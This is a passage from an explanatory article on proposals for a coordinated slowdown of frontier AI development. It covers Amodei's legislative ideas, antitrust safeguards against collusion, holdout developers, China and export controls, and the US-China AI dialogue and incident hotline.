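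Amodei's legislative proposals answer some of this. The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most startups would be exempt, although a challenger would come under them just as it began to threaten the leaders. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that obeying the new law shouldn't protect companies from liability and that states should mostly be free to go further. But critics have reason to wait for the actual text, because in October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state rules on several safety issues. Two days after either the full draft became public or Politico first reported on it (Tech Trenches' account is unclear), an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part.

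Felstead agrees that deals between competitors deserve suspicion and opposes any general exemption for AI developers. He favors a narrow mechanism with conditions that would stop companies from using it as cover for collusion. For instance, the companies could exclude prices and product plans from their exchanges and let a government agency set the limits. The limits could also expire once the companies had adequate safeguards, which would make them of little use to a cartel.

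The critics may well be right that a slowdown would save the companies money. If so, the companies would find the slowdown easier to keep to, because each would gain less by speeding up again. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether the companies were slowing down for safety or for profit.

### Developers outside the arrangement

An agreement that leaves out a strong developer may only change who is ahead. Anthropic warned in its June essay that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It wanted several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped.

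Support among American companies is uneven. Musk endorsed pacing, but xAI's employees were missing from the July letter. Hassabis endorsed it too, yet Google kept up its rapid releases. Amodei prefers regulation to voluntary review because it would cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily."

Democratic victories in November's midterm elections made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times. But Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's proposed speed limit still had no bill text, sponsor or committee at the end of the month.

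### China

American law wouldn't apply to Chinese developers. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, so a six-week slowdown that China didn't match would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and a year-long one could use up all of it.

Amodei wants both to negotiate and to protect the lead. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the agreements he suggested, from easiest to hardest. Governments could first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. They could then require safety tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest agreement would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei argues that slowing progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

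He also supports three bills that would tighten American export controls, including one to track Nvidia's chips abroad more closely. A larger lead would make it easier for American companies to slow down. But controls designed to hold China back could also convince Beijing that talk of pacing is a way to keep China behind. Tirpitz similarly saw little reason to open German shipyards while his fleet was weaker than Britain's.

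Axios reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue." China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to the Express Tribune. Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term "super intelligence," so China's public response was positive, but it didn't amount to accepting a slowdown. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

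In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the incident hotline and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. Hotlines were also the first measure on the 2023 workshop's list. A hotline could help the two governments avoid misreading an accident, but neither would learn from it how fast the other's companies were training their next models.
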